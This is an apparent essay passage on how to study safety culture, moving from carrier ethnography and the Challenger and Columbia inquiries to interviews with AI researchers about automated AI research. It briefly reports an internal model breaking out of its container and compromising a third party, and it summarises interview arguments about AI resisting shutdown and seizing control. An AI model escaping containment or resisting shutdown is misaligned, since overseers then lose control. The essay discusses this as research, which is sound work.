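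The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more personal criticism. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he had argued that accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and where trouble spreads quickly. According to Bourrier, he accused the Berkeley researchers of "going native", or getting so close to the people they studied that they lost their objectivity. Their own article gives him some support. They published it in a Naval War College journal, thanked the Navy as "our gracious host" and warned against cutting ships' time at sea. La Porte had also been a Marine Corps attack pilot. But the researchers probably hadn't lost all objectivity, since they reported the shortened workup and wrote that the Navy was reluctant to admit it wasn't ready until a situation was "far into the red zone".

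In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan published a book on nuclear weapons safety that presented the Berkeley group's work as an optimistic theory and Perrow's as a pessimistic rival. He sided with Perrow after finding a history of close calls behind an apparently good safety record. La Porte replied that the group had never been competing with Perrow and that their research followed on from his, but Perrow disagreed. The dispute arose partly because Perrow and Sagan mostly read documents written after something had gone wrong, while the Berkeley group mostly observed days when nothing did. Both sides could be right, since an aircraft carrier may have far fewer accidents than expected and still eventually have a terrible one.

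Sympathy can also make ethnographers too ready to believe workers who trust their own judgment over the rules. Mascini and colleagues turned ideas from ethnographic studies into survey questions for maintenance staff and managers at a Dutch energy company, and 265 people (31%) replied. Respondents who thought their colleagues made good use of practical know-how reported fewer incidents and accidents, while those who saw more room for personal discretion reported more. These are self-reports from a minority of the staff, but they are a reason to be careful with the linemen's explanation for not wearing their goggles.

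### Who lets the researcher in

An organization that agrees to a study may be unusually confident about its safety, and it can steer visitors towards its best teams. The Berkeley group reduced this problem by following two ships under four captains and placing researchers in different parts of each ship. They also declined to give recommendations, which may have made them less threatening. Bourrier thinks negotiating access is almost half the job. She doubts it has become easier since the 1980s, and describes on-site committees that monitor researchers closely and make it harder to build trust.

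Gusterson's approach left his hosts with less control, because the laboratory could keep him out of its buildings but not out of the town. The drawback of this independence was that he never saw the work.

### The effect of being observed

People's tendency to behave differently when a researcher is watching is often called the Hawthorne effect. The name comes from experiments at an American telephone equipment factory in the 1920s and 1930s, in which output seemed to rise whatever the researchers changed. Later analysts have doubted those results, but the worry that observation changes behavior is reasonable. The effect is probably largest where good behavior is easy and obviously what the researcher wants to see, such as putting on goggles.

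Ethnographers usually answer the concern that people behave differently when watched by saying that people get used to them, or are too busy to change how they act. This is plausible for a flight deck, where crews might set the arresting gear between six hundred and a thousand times on a heavy day, but less so for a planning meeting. Officers could also be on their best behavior for a visit of five to ten days. Rochlin, in *How to Hunt a Very Reliable Organization* (2011), writes that the fieldwork was as intimate as if the researchers had taken part, but that the work was too complex and risky for them to do more than observe, which means they never became ordinary members of the crew.

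People tend to be more careful when they are watched, so an observer can trust the lapses she sees more than the good conduct. The strained exercise after the shortened workup is therefore better evidence than the friendly arguments over the flying schedule. But observers have biases too. Silbey's students noticed that they tended to write down conflict and rule-breaking and leave out agreement and compliance, and Evans and colleagues say they learned to correct for this.

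### Whether a second observer would agree

*Accuracy in Ethnography* (The Faculty Lounge, 2019) suggests that ethnographers seem too willing to accept one another's claims, and recommends testing those claims against documents and circumstances, as a lawyer would. Gusterson tried a different check, ending his book with fourteen pages of comments by nine of its subjects, including laboratory workers, church leaders and antinuclear activists, according to Danny Reviews' *Nuclear Rites* (1998). Subjects can use such comments to correct mistakes about themselves and object to an unfair reading, but they are less likely to notice that he has missed an assumption they all share.

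In *What Is the Place of Safety in Science?*, Silbey proposed comparing fieldworkers who worked in a team, in a looser collaboration or alone. She would assess how accurately they described laboratory practice and how well they inferred what danger and safety meant to the scientists.

Evans and colleagues report that students on the team sent in field notes every week and met to go through them. Sometimes two of them had attended the same meeting, or had heard about the same accident from different people, and they discussed where their notes differed. They crossed out impressions that nobody could have observed and looked for memos and emails. Evans and colleagues conclude that working as a team made the findings more valid, but they support this with examples, such as the closed laboratory, and don't count how often observers agreed.

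The researchers had more trouble with interpretation. They tried to sort their material into a common set of categories but gave up, because the students came from different disciplines and wanted to write different papers. So several observers may agree on what happened but not on how to classify it. Weekly meetings also make agreement less convincing, since people who discuss their notes under the same professor tend to converge. In a stricter test, two people would observe the same team for the same month and write separate accounts before speaking to each other.

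### From flight decks to screens

Some of this should carry over to AI companies. A researcher could find out who is allowed to stop a launch and whether anyone ever has. If staff tell her that the company once held back a model over safety, she can trace the story as Silbey's students did. If the company cuts testing by two weeks to meet a deadline, she can watch whether the people who judge the results become more lenient.

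Seeing the work would be harder. On a carrier, people work together on large equipment and say aloud what they are doing. An engineer at an AI company can drop a failed test by deleting a line from a file, perhaps at home, and an observer sitting beside her would only see her type. A researcher would need the record of code changes, the team's messages and the logs of test runs. With full access to these, the researcher might learn more than the Berkeley group did, because logs can include mistakes that people caught and fixed, which the Navy never recorded. Without that access, the researcher would learn, much as Gusterson did, what people believe about the danger but not how they handle a bad result.

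Carrier crews also know what their accidents look like. Arresting gear set for too heavy a plane can tear out the tailhook, and gear set for too light a plane can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. The Navy has written many such lessons into its manuals. That knowledge helped the researchers recognize when a ship was taking more risk. Some of the accidents people fear from advanced AI have never happened, so an observer could watch a team skip a check and nobody in the room would know whether it mattered. Deference to expertise is also harder, because it may not be obvious who the expert is on a failure that nobody has seen.

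What a researcher learns also depends on which people they observe. Silbey (2009) argues in *Taming Prometheus* that talk of safety culture often puts responsibility on the workers with the least authority and hides conflicts of interest and differences in power. On the carrier, the workup was shortened because of the budget, and the crew bore the strain. At an AI company, an executive might cut testing time because of a promise to an investor, and a researcher who spent a year with the engineers could see the effects of that decision without seeing it made.

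## Accident inquiries and the distortions of hindsight

After a serious accident, investigators can often get internal memos, records of meetings, and answers from reluctant witnesses, none of which Gusterson had at Livermore. *Studying organisational cultures and their effects on safety* (Hopkins, 2006) treats the use of this material as a third way to study culture, alongside surveys and ethnography. Researchers who could never have demanded the documents can read them once an inquiry has published them. The drawback is that an inquiry starts when everyone already knows the outcome.

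Strauch (2015), who works for the US National Transportation Safety Board, is warier. In *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?*, he suggests that investigators should examine what a company decided and did, and infer its culture from that, rather than try to assess the culture directly. One of his examples is a large vessel that hit a highway bridge. The company had done more than regulations required, audits had found only minor faults, and its staff thought the crew had good safety habits. The investigation showed that the crew worked less safely than the staff believed.

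### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of its booster rockets, had failed in the cold and let hot gas through. A presidential commission learned that engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had objected to the launch in a teleconference the night before, and that managers had gone ahead anyway. Shuttles had been coming back with damaged O-rings for years. The commission's report described managers who were under great schedule pressure and had broken safety rules. Most people concluded that the managers had knowingly taken a chance.

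The sociologist Diane Vaughan also began studying the Challenger accident expecting to find "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind", as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains that she was comparing cases of organizational misconduct and wanted one from outside business. She planned to write a chapter, but ten years after the accident she published a 500-page book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which argues that the managers made a terrible mistake while following the rules.

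The commission could demand every document about the boosters, and it left its evidence in the National Archives, which gave Vaughan more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. She also had about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators, and nearly 60% of the people they interviewed had never testified to the commission. She used a freedom of information request to get the engineering risk assessments for every shuttle launch. She interviewed NASA and contractor staff herself, and went back to many of them over several years.

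She needed evidence of broken rules to show misconduct, so she closely studied the three most controversial apparent violations. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that the managers had followed NASA's rules.

Some of the confusion was about NASA's terms. In 1985, after serious O-ring damage on one flight, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager then waived it before every remaining flight up to Challenger. Members of the commission were angry because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, such a constraint required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception once engineers had done the review.

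The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the boosters' charts, and he compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, and then found a 1981 document that explained them. Engineers could not remove every risk from an experimental vehicle, so before each launch they had to decide whether the remaining risks were acceptable, and they used the phrase in all their assessments.

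The commission also misread a 1977 memo by the NASA technician Leon Ray. It reported that Ray had called the booster design "unacceptable", but he had written that making no change to the design was unacceptable. He listed several possible changes and later joined the team that made them.

### Normalization of deviance

Vaughan abandoned her hypothesis, arranged all the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 in chronological order, and found the same sequence recurring. Engineers found damage that the design wasn't supposed to allow and treated it as a possible sign of danger. They analyzed it and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. The shuttle flew and came back, so that amount of damage became a precedent, and the next time slightly worse damage seemed tolerable too. She called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to regard departures from what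 they expected as acceptable. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the charts used to support these earlier decisions.

She gives several reasons why nobody stopped it. NASA had a tight budget and a crowded schedule, and its engineers and managers regarded compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of engineering. One manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost money, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences. The warnings were also easy to misread, because a flight with damage might be followed by several without any. She uses the term structural secrecy for another reason, which is that the people who could have intervened saw very little of the problem. Engineers at the lowest level of the pre-launch review argued all day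 over thick packages of charts, but by the top level this had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes.

The booster documents come close to recording, step by step, how one of Schein's assumptions forms. A simple interview might have found little of this. Someone who asked NASA's booster engineers in 1985 whether they followed the safety rules would probably have heard an honest yes. To learn anything useful, the interviewer would have had to ask how much O-ring damage they accepted and how much they had accepted three years earlier.

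### How the commission went wrong

Vaughan at first repeated the commission's mistakes because she started from the first volume of its report, a summary. She later studied how the commission had worked. The President had given it three months, so it relied on investigators to brief it and recommend witnesses. Members searched the documents by name and keyword, which brought up alarming sentences without the decisions before and after them. They pulled the charts for the boosters but not for other parts, so they couldn't see that the phrase "acceptable risk" appeared everywhere.

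The commission's choice of witnesses distorted its account the most. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, and the commission called the seven who had opposed the launch and none of those who had favored it. That was a natural way to find out who had foreseen the disaster, but it made the argument that night look like one between good engineers and bad managers, and it hid how uncertain the evidence had been. A researcher who wants to use an inquiry as evidence about culture should therefore read the transcripts and documents, and treat the summary report as one interpretation of them.

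### What critics dispute

Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan's book mostly persuasive but thinks it excuses the managers too easily. People can follow a procedure exactly and still use it as cover. Meiksins concedes that there is no clear evidence of this at NASA, but points out that it is circular to argue that people did nothing wrong because they followed the rules. He also notes that Vaughan had limited access to events at Morton Thiokol. Its engineers recommended against the launch without firm data, which was extremely unusual, so they may have been more worried beforehand than their paperwork suggests. This is a good objection to any study based on official documents, because a signed risk assessment records only what a group agreed to sign, and some of the people who signed may have had doubts.

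Vaughan sent her manuscript to the NASA and contractor staff she had interviewed. Their corrections were mostly small and factual. Only Roger Boisjoly, who had argued hardest against the launch, objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the press had treated them as villains and Vaughan concluded that they had made an honest mistake.

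She also knew which part had failed when she traced the decisions about it. More than 700 shuttle parts had the same official rating as the boosters for how bad a failure would be, and NASA probably accepted flaws in some of the others for years without an accident. Her study explains how people came to accept a danger, but it can't show how often such acceptance ends in disaster.

### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. Foam from its external fuel tank had struck it 81.9 seconds into the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the accident with the loss of Challenger in a chapter built around the normalization of deviance. The shuttle's design allowed for neither foam strikes nor O-ring damage. After the first foam strike, engineers decided the shuttle could tolerate such strikes, and NASA came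 to label later ones "in-family", meaning within its experience. In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave this a lower status than they had given earlier losses of foam from the same place, and they let the deadline for corrective action slip until after Columbia's flight.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board tried, as Vaughan had, to see each decision as people saw it when they made it. It concluded that Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette was possible only in hindsight, because a person playing roulette knows that the next shot might kill. It also found that NASA did react to problems that looked serious. When engineers found faulty wiring, for example, NASA stopped launching, sometimes for months, but its staff had wrongly classed foam as a less serious problem. The board added that individuals were still accountable for their actions,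 but that replacing them would not solve NASA's problems.

Vaughan had written in 1996 that new people in the same jobs would face the same pressures, and had predicted another accident. The prediction deserves some credit because she published it in advance. But she gave no date or cause, and people with other theories could also have predicted that an experimental vehicle would eventually fail again. The board's agreement with her isn't independent confirmation either, since it used her concept to organize the evidence.

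The booster engineers left a trail of increasingly worried memos before the Challenger accident, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no such trail about foam. Perhaps nobody was worried, or those who were didn't write it down. According to Vaughan, at a press conference a few days after the Columbia accident, the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam about the size of the one that had hit Columbia, dismissed it as a probable cause and said, "We were comfortable with it." The assumption that foam was not a serious danger had persisted even after the accident, and outsiders seldom hear such an assumption stated so plainly.

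### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a last sentence giving the outcome, which was different for each group: a British victory, a Gurka victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage.

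Students who didn't know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, which gave him 24 such comparisons. In all 24, people who believed an outcome had happened thought it had been more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkas had won. This effect may matter more for interviews than the one on probabilities, because interviewees who don't realize that their view of what is important has changed will leave some facts out,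 and the interviewer won't know to ask about them.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students tried to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, and the shift was 8.7 points. Neither shift was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points, so asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped.

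These students were judging other people's wars and therapy, whereas an interviewee remembers her own opinions. Fischhoff also summarizes a study that is closer to an interview. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to remember their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought hadn't.

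Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists one success from 2021 and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The successful study, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment most like an interview, in which people tried to ignore the outcome, and found a moderately large effect. I still expect hindsight to distort interviews, but I wouldn't count on the distortion being any particular number of percentage points.

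### Executives who misremember their own strategy

Hindsight bias is one form of retrospective bias, which is any distortion that arises because people report past events from memory. Management researchers have long worried about this, since much of what they know about company decisions comes from asking managers afterwards. In 1985 Huber and Power reviewed the common sources of inaccuracy in such reports and offered guidelines for reducing them.

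Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, had chief executives describe their firms' current strategies and, two years later, recall what those strategies had been. In 58% of cases the second account didn't agree with the first, which Golden had validated. The errors appeared to be systematic, and he suggests that the executives had either forgotten or were trying to present their past behavior in a good light. Both explanations would apply to an AI company executive describing how carefully the company tested a model two years ago.

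In *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) reexamined the study and thought the situation "not so dire". They argued that retrospective reports are usable if the measure that produces them is reliable and valid, and that researchers should neither reject them nor use them indiscriminately. This is a sensible reply, because errors that seem to come from poor memory can come from a poor question. An executive who has to sum up a whole firm's strategy might give a different answer the following week. A good question removes that source of error, but it can't bring back something the executive has forgotten or make him admit something embarrassing.

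### Ways to reduce the distortion

People can't ignore an outcome when asked to, so "What did you think at the time?" is a weak question on its own. The researcher also needs a record from before the outcome, such as a message, a test log or a draft. The Challenger case shows that these documents need careful reading too. The researcher has to learn what the words meant inside the organization and read the whole thread rather than search it for "danger".

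Building the timeline before the interviews also helps. Vaughan put off interviewing the five most important NASA managers until 1992 because she thought they would only repeat their public testimony unless she knew enough to ask something new. The first interviews then lasted four to eight hours each. But the managers were recalling events from more than six years earlier, after a great deal of public argument about them. Few researchers should wait that long. For a model release, a month spent on documents would be a reasonable compromise, if the company provides them. An interviewer cannot demand documents, and a company can distort the timeline by choosing which ones to share.

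Interviewers should ask about particular events. Someone else can confirm the answer to "Who did you tell about the result?", whereas the answer to "Do you take safety seriously?" is a general impression that the outcome can easily color. Researchers should also choose releases to study without regard to how they turned out, and interview people on both sides of any disagreement, which the commission failed to do.

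The best protection against hindsight bias is to interview people before anyone knows the outcome and then interview them again afterward. The Nixon study worked because the researchers had the original predictions on paper. This approach takes patience, and an engineer who tells a researcher that a launch worries her may then behave differently. For some of the dangers people fear from AI, the outcome may also stay unknown for years, which makes predictions harder to check but means that hindsight has had less chance to distort people's accounts.

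### An interview about a past release

In the earlier example, an engineer's test produced dangerous instructions in 6 of 50 attempts two days before a launch. If the model has caused no obvious harm six months later and a researcher asks her whether the company handled safety well on that release, she will probably say yes and might not mention the test.

A better-prepared researcher first asks for the test logs, the launch checklist and the team's messages from that week. The logs show that a run at 10:40 on Tuesday morning had 6 failures and that a second run at 2:05 that afternoon, with reworded prompts, had 1. At 10:52 the engineer had written to a colleague, "I don't see how we ship this." The checklist, which the team lead signed on Wednesday, lists only the second result, under the heading "known issue".

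The researcher keeps these to herself at first, because showing them would shape what the engineer remembers. She asks the engineer to go through Tuesday from when the first result came in, including who she told, what they said and what she did next. The engineer calls it a false alarm. The researcher then shows her the message and asks what she had learned by Wednesday that she didn't know at 10:52. If the engineer says the first prompts were unrealistic, the researcher can look at both sets of prompts and judge for herself. If the engineer can only think of the lead seeming satisfied, the team probably talked her out of a concern without new evidence.

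"Known issue" may be another term that outsiders misread, like "waiver", so the researcher asks what it means and looks at how the team used it in its last ten launches, including the ones nobody remembers. The team might always have accepted 1 failure in 50 and twice delayed a launch because the rate was higher. Or it might have accepted 1 in 500 two years ago, 1 in 100 last year and 1 in 50 now, with nobody able to recall a decision to change the limit. The second pattern would closely resemble NASA's gradual acceptance of O-ring damage before the Challenger accident.

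The next model is due out in three weeks. Before she leaves, the researcher asks how likely it is that users will get dangerous instructions from it within three months of the launch. The engineer says 15% and the lead says 2%. The researcher writes down both answers with the date. When the three months are up, she asks each of them what they had predicted, and only then takes out her notes.

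## Interviews with AI researchers about severe risks

Researchers who have interviewed staff at frontier AI companies have mostly asked what AI might do in the future, rather than how the company handled its last release. The answers are still somewhat relevant to safety culture, because people who think a technology could be catastrophic have a reason to handle it carefully, though their company may not let them.

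*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of this kind. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research themselves. If such systems designed better successors, and those successors did the same, progress might eventually continue without human help, a scenario called an intelligence explosion.

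Seven of the 25 interviewees were research scientists at frontier AI companies, which the study defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four more had left such companies. Nine were academics, from professors to PhD students, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions. These covered how AI might speed up research, what companies would do with such systems, how worried people were, and whether governments should set "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a big response if crossed.

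Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would make other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way, although 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth.

### Companies and universities

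Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement of current methods, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognize such ideas in advance.

The two groups also described very different workplaces. Every interviewee at a frontier company said that people regularly discussed the subject at work, and one was impressed that leaders "talk openly" about the dangers and encourage staff to think about them. Academics described a culture of skepticism, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

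Interviewees attributed this gap partly to people who believe in the technology leaving universities to work on it, and partly to company staff having seen one objection after another proved wrong as AI improved. Skeptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need investors. Which explanation is right matters a lot for safety culture, because if companies mainly hire people who are already worried, the worry could fade as they grow and hire people who aren't.

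Schein would probably take the "crackpot" remark as a sign of an assumption, since it dismisses the speaker rather than the argument. Academics may therefore have examined their skepticism no more closely than company researchers have examined their confidence. The core questions did not include an equivalent for company staff: what could a colleague say about AI that would make everyone at work think she was a crackpot?

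### Keeping the best models inside

According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to keep the most advanced systems increasingly for internal use. The detailed results are less one-sided. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, 4 expected public release, and 6 thought it would depend on things like government action or the company's own policies. Even adding all 6 to the 10 gives only 16, so it is safer to report that half of those who answered clearly expected companies to keep the models internal.

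Their reasons are more useful than the totals. In 12 interviews, people argued that releasing a model that speeds up research would help competitors. In 10, they said computing power is scarce and a company might gain more by using it for research than for serving customers. On the other side, people raised the need for revenue and investment in 10 interviews and the possibility of government intervention in seven, and one company researcher expected an FBI raid.

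If these models stay internal, safety culture will matter more, because outside users and researchers won't be able to find problems that the company's own tests missed.

The interviews also leave a dated record of what people expected, which is valuable because people remember their own predictions badly. Field's follow-up essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), points to an internal OpenAI model that broke out of its container in July 2026 and compromised a third party. The incident shows that a powerful model can cause trouble before any release, but it is weak evidence that companies will keep their best models to themselves, since they have always tested models internally first. The essay also lists top results at the International Mathematical Olympiad among the milestones that AI has passed since the interviews, but one interviewee had already mentioned those results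 as recent, so even a careful author can lose track of what people knew at the time.

### Earlier interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates asked when they expected AI with general human abilities, then presented the arguments that very capable systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut down. In a talk on the first 86 interviews, Gates reported that researchers were much less willing to accept the argument about shutdown. Only about 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind knew of it, so some of the gap between companies and universities already existed in 2022.

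Gates often argued back. When interviewees said they could physically stop a dangerous AI, for example, Gates replied that a clever system might anticipate this. Arguing back is a good way to find out how well someone has thought through a position, but it makes opinions harder to measure because some people will agree just to be polite.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more disagreement than he expected. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control, while two explicitly rejected it. Four said recklessness or a lack of care by AI developers might contribute to a catastrophe. When asked about their own movement's mistakes, some said it had helped start an AI race by supporting the leading companies.

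Two smaller projects studied the automation of AI research. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight researchers. They all thought AI would first speed up research by taking over engineering work such as coding and debugging, but they disagreed about how soon. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They asked each interviewee to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The interviewees guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, and most thought the main limit would be the time and computing power that experiments need.

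Field and colleagues' study appears to be the latest in which staff at frontier AI developers discuss severe risks at length. *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026) includes interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, but those interviews are about the value of research with human participants.

### Getting people to talk

Political scientists and business researchers call this sort of work elite interviewing. The people they want to interview are few and busy, are often protected by assistants or press offices, and lose nothing by refusing. How an interviewer gets around these obstacles affects who ends up in the sample.

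| Project | Interviews | Who took part | How the interviewers chose or found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 97, in 2022 | AI researchers, many of them graduate students | Random cold emails to conference authors (92), recommendations (5) |
| McLean | 17, in 2023–24 | AI safety experts | Varied views and backgrounds, seniority, ease of contact |
| Forethought | 5, in 2024 | Current or former staff of leading AI companies | Professional networks |
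| Owen | 8, published in 2024 | Researchers from industry, nonprofits and universities | Papers at leading conferences, or similar experience |
| Field and colleagues | 25, in 2025 | Company, academic and nonprofit researchers | Papers on the subject (7), conference workshops (8), contacts and referrals (10) |

Cold contact yields few interviews. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors responded, so the sample favored friendly people with time to spare. For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), a study of AI developers and privacy in Europe, researchers approached more than 150 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 17 of them. They found another eight through personal contacts and referrals.

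An insider can recruit participants much more successfully. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), researchers wrote to 18 people from online communities and heard back from one. They then found 13 participants through emails within Microsoft and referrals from the people who answered, so they dropped the one outsider and limited the study to Microsoft. That was reasonable for a study of workplace tools, but it would be riskier for a study of safety culture, because whoever controls access to the staff can steer the interviewer towards teams likely to give a favourable account.

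*Content Moderation Futures* (2025), based on workshops with people who moderate online platforms, describes nondisclosure agreements that stop many technology workers from discussing their work openly, even with researchers. Someone bound by such an agreement may still feel free to discuss the future of AI in general terms. This could be one reason interviewers have learned more about intelligence explosions than about recent safety tests.

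Referrals help an interviewer get past some of these barriers, but people tend to recommend people they know. Field and colleagues tried to counter this by asking interviewees to name people who might disagree with them. They also relied on contacts from MATS, a program for AI safety researchers that funded the study, and those contacts were probably more worried than the average employee. The circle of people involved is small. Krueger, who helped run the study, had been one of McLean's interviewees, and Gates had commented on McLean's draft. Many of McLean's interviewees criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential AI safety organization, but he had little chance to include its side because none of the staff he approached were available.

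Access also depends on goodwill, because an interviewer who relies on referrals may get fewer of them after an awkward conversation. Field and colleagues let people skip questions and review their quotes before publication, which is fair to the participants and probably persuaded some to take part. Their questions were also comfortable. They asked whether colleagues talked about automated research and how people felt about it, but none of their core questions was about a time when the interviewee's own company had put speed before safety.

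Company researchers who discuss severe risks every week will have practiced answers. These answers may be sincere, and they're often clearer than improvised ones. But they show what people at the company have learned to say, which is an espoused value in Schein's sense. To learn more, an interviewer could ask what the last discussion was about, who disagreed, and what anyone did differently the next day.

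### The other 157

Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 25 (13.7%) agreed. Of those 25, 20 named automated research among the most severe and urgent risks. The views of the other 157 people are unknown. If none of them would have named it, 20 of the 182 people invited hold that view, or 11%. If all of them would have, 177 do, or 97%. The true share is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the interviews alone can't narrow the range.

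For most of the people invited to hold this view, at least 72 of the missing 157, or 46%, would have to share it. That many may well share it, since Field and colleagues looked for people who had written papers on "recursive self-improvement" and people from workshops on related subjects. But this selection makes the number less informative about everyone else, because people who study a danger are more likely than their colleagues to think it important, and people who think it important are more likely to accept an interview about it. The range of 11% to 97% also covers only the people invited, who weren't a random sample.

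A bigger study with a similar response rate would have the same problem. The research group AI Impacts got 2,778 responses to its 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to its *FAQ*, the response rate was 15%, and the organizers worked hard to reduce non-response bias. If 80% of the respondents held some view, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 12% to 97%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond.

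How well a sample represents a group also depends on whether people's reasons for taking part are related to their views. Gates had a lower response rate than Field and colleagues, but chose conference authors at random and didn't mention AI risk in the first email. People who agree to an interview about intelligence explosions probably differ from their colleagues in what they think about AI, while people who agree because they are friendly and have free time may not differ much. Gates's percentages may therefore be more accurate for conference authors, except where Gates had argued with people before counting their answers.

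Semi-structured interviews also produce awkward counts because not every subject comes up every time. McLean warns that when he reports that a certain number of people held a view, it means at least that many held it, and the rest may never have discussed it. In Field and colleagues' study, three people raised a conflict between commercial incentives and safety. It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 22 saw no conflict. (One person also devised all the categories, and an AI model sorted the transcripts for the charts.)

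Interviews are much better evidence of what reasons researchers have than of how common those reasons are. One person is enough to show that a reason exists, and others can then judge whether it's any good. For example, one former company researcher suggested that computing power costing $100,000 might do research worth $1,000,000 in salaries. If so, a company would have a strong incentive to use its best model internally instead of selling access to it. A regulator could look for that incentive in a company's accounts without knowing how many researchers had thought of it. The list of reasons may still be incomplete, because interviewers can reach saturation and still miss the reasons of a whole group that didn't take part.

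Numbers from interviews also tend to lose their caveats when they are repeated. Forethought warns that its five interviewees came from the interviewers' own networks and best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives the same range as an estimate from research "based on interviews with AI researchers", but doesn't say how many were interviewed. Something similar happened with Field and colleagues' findings on transparency. Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, over fixed red lines. The abstract reports that almost all favored transparency measures, and in his essay Field writes that interviewees "universally agreed" on the need for visibility. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can favor transparency without preferring it to red lines, but a reader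 who saw only the essay would think the interviews had settled more than they did.

### Worried employees and company conduct

Even if most researchers at a frontier AI company are worried, the company may not be careful. Workers at the Texas City refinery feared a catastrophe, and nobody would have called their fear evidence of a safe culture.

The comparison isn't exact, because those workers feared the condition of their own plant, while AI researchers may fear the technology in general and trust their own employer. An interviewer should find out which fear a researcher has. The same person could give very different answers to "Are you worried about AI?" and "Are you worried about the model your team is releasing in May?"

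A more general argument is that responsible employees can make up an irresponsible company. An engineer who refuses to work on something risky can expect the company to replace her, so she would lose her job and might achieve little. A chief executive who slows down can expect competitors to overtake the company. Both may carry on while wishing that everyone would stop. The most worried people may turn down jobs at the company or resign, and managers may share alarming results with only a few colleagues, so those who remain have less reason to object. This can happen without anyone planning it, and the company's finances don't correct it, because a disaster that destroys the company and much else is no worse financially for its shareholders than bankruptcy.

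Frontier company staff have publicly accepted part of this argument. In July 2026, employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Field counted 1,224 signatures. This count shows the minimum number of employees willing to sign such a warning, which 25 anonymous interviews can't show, but it doesn't show what share of staff agree.

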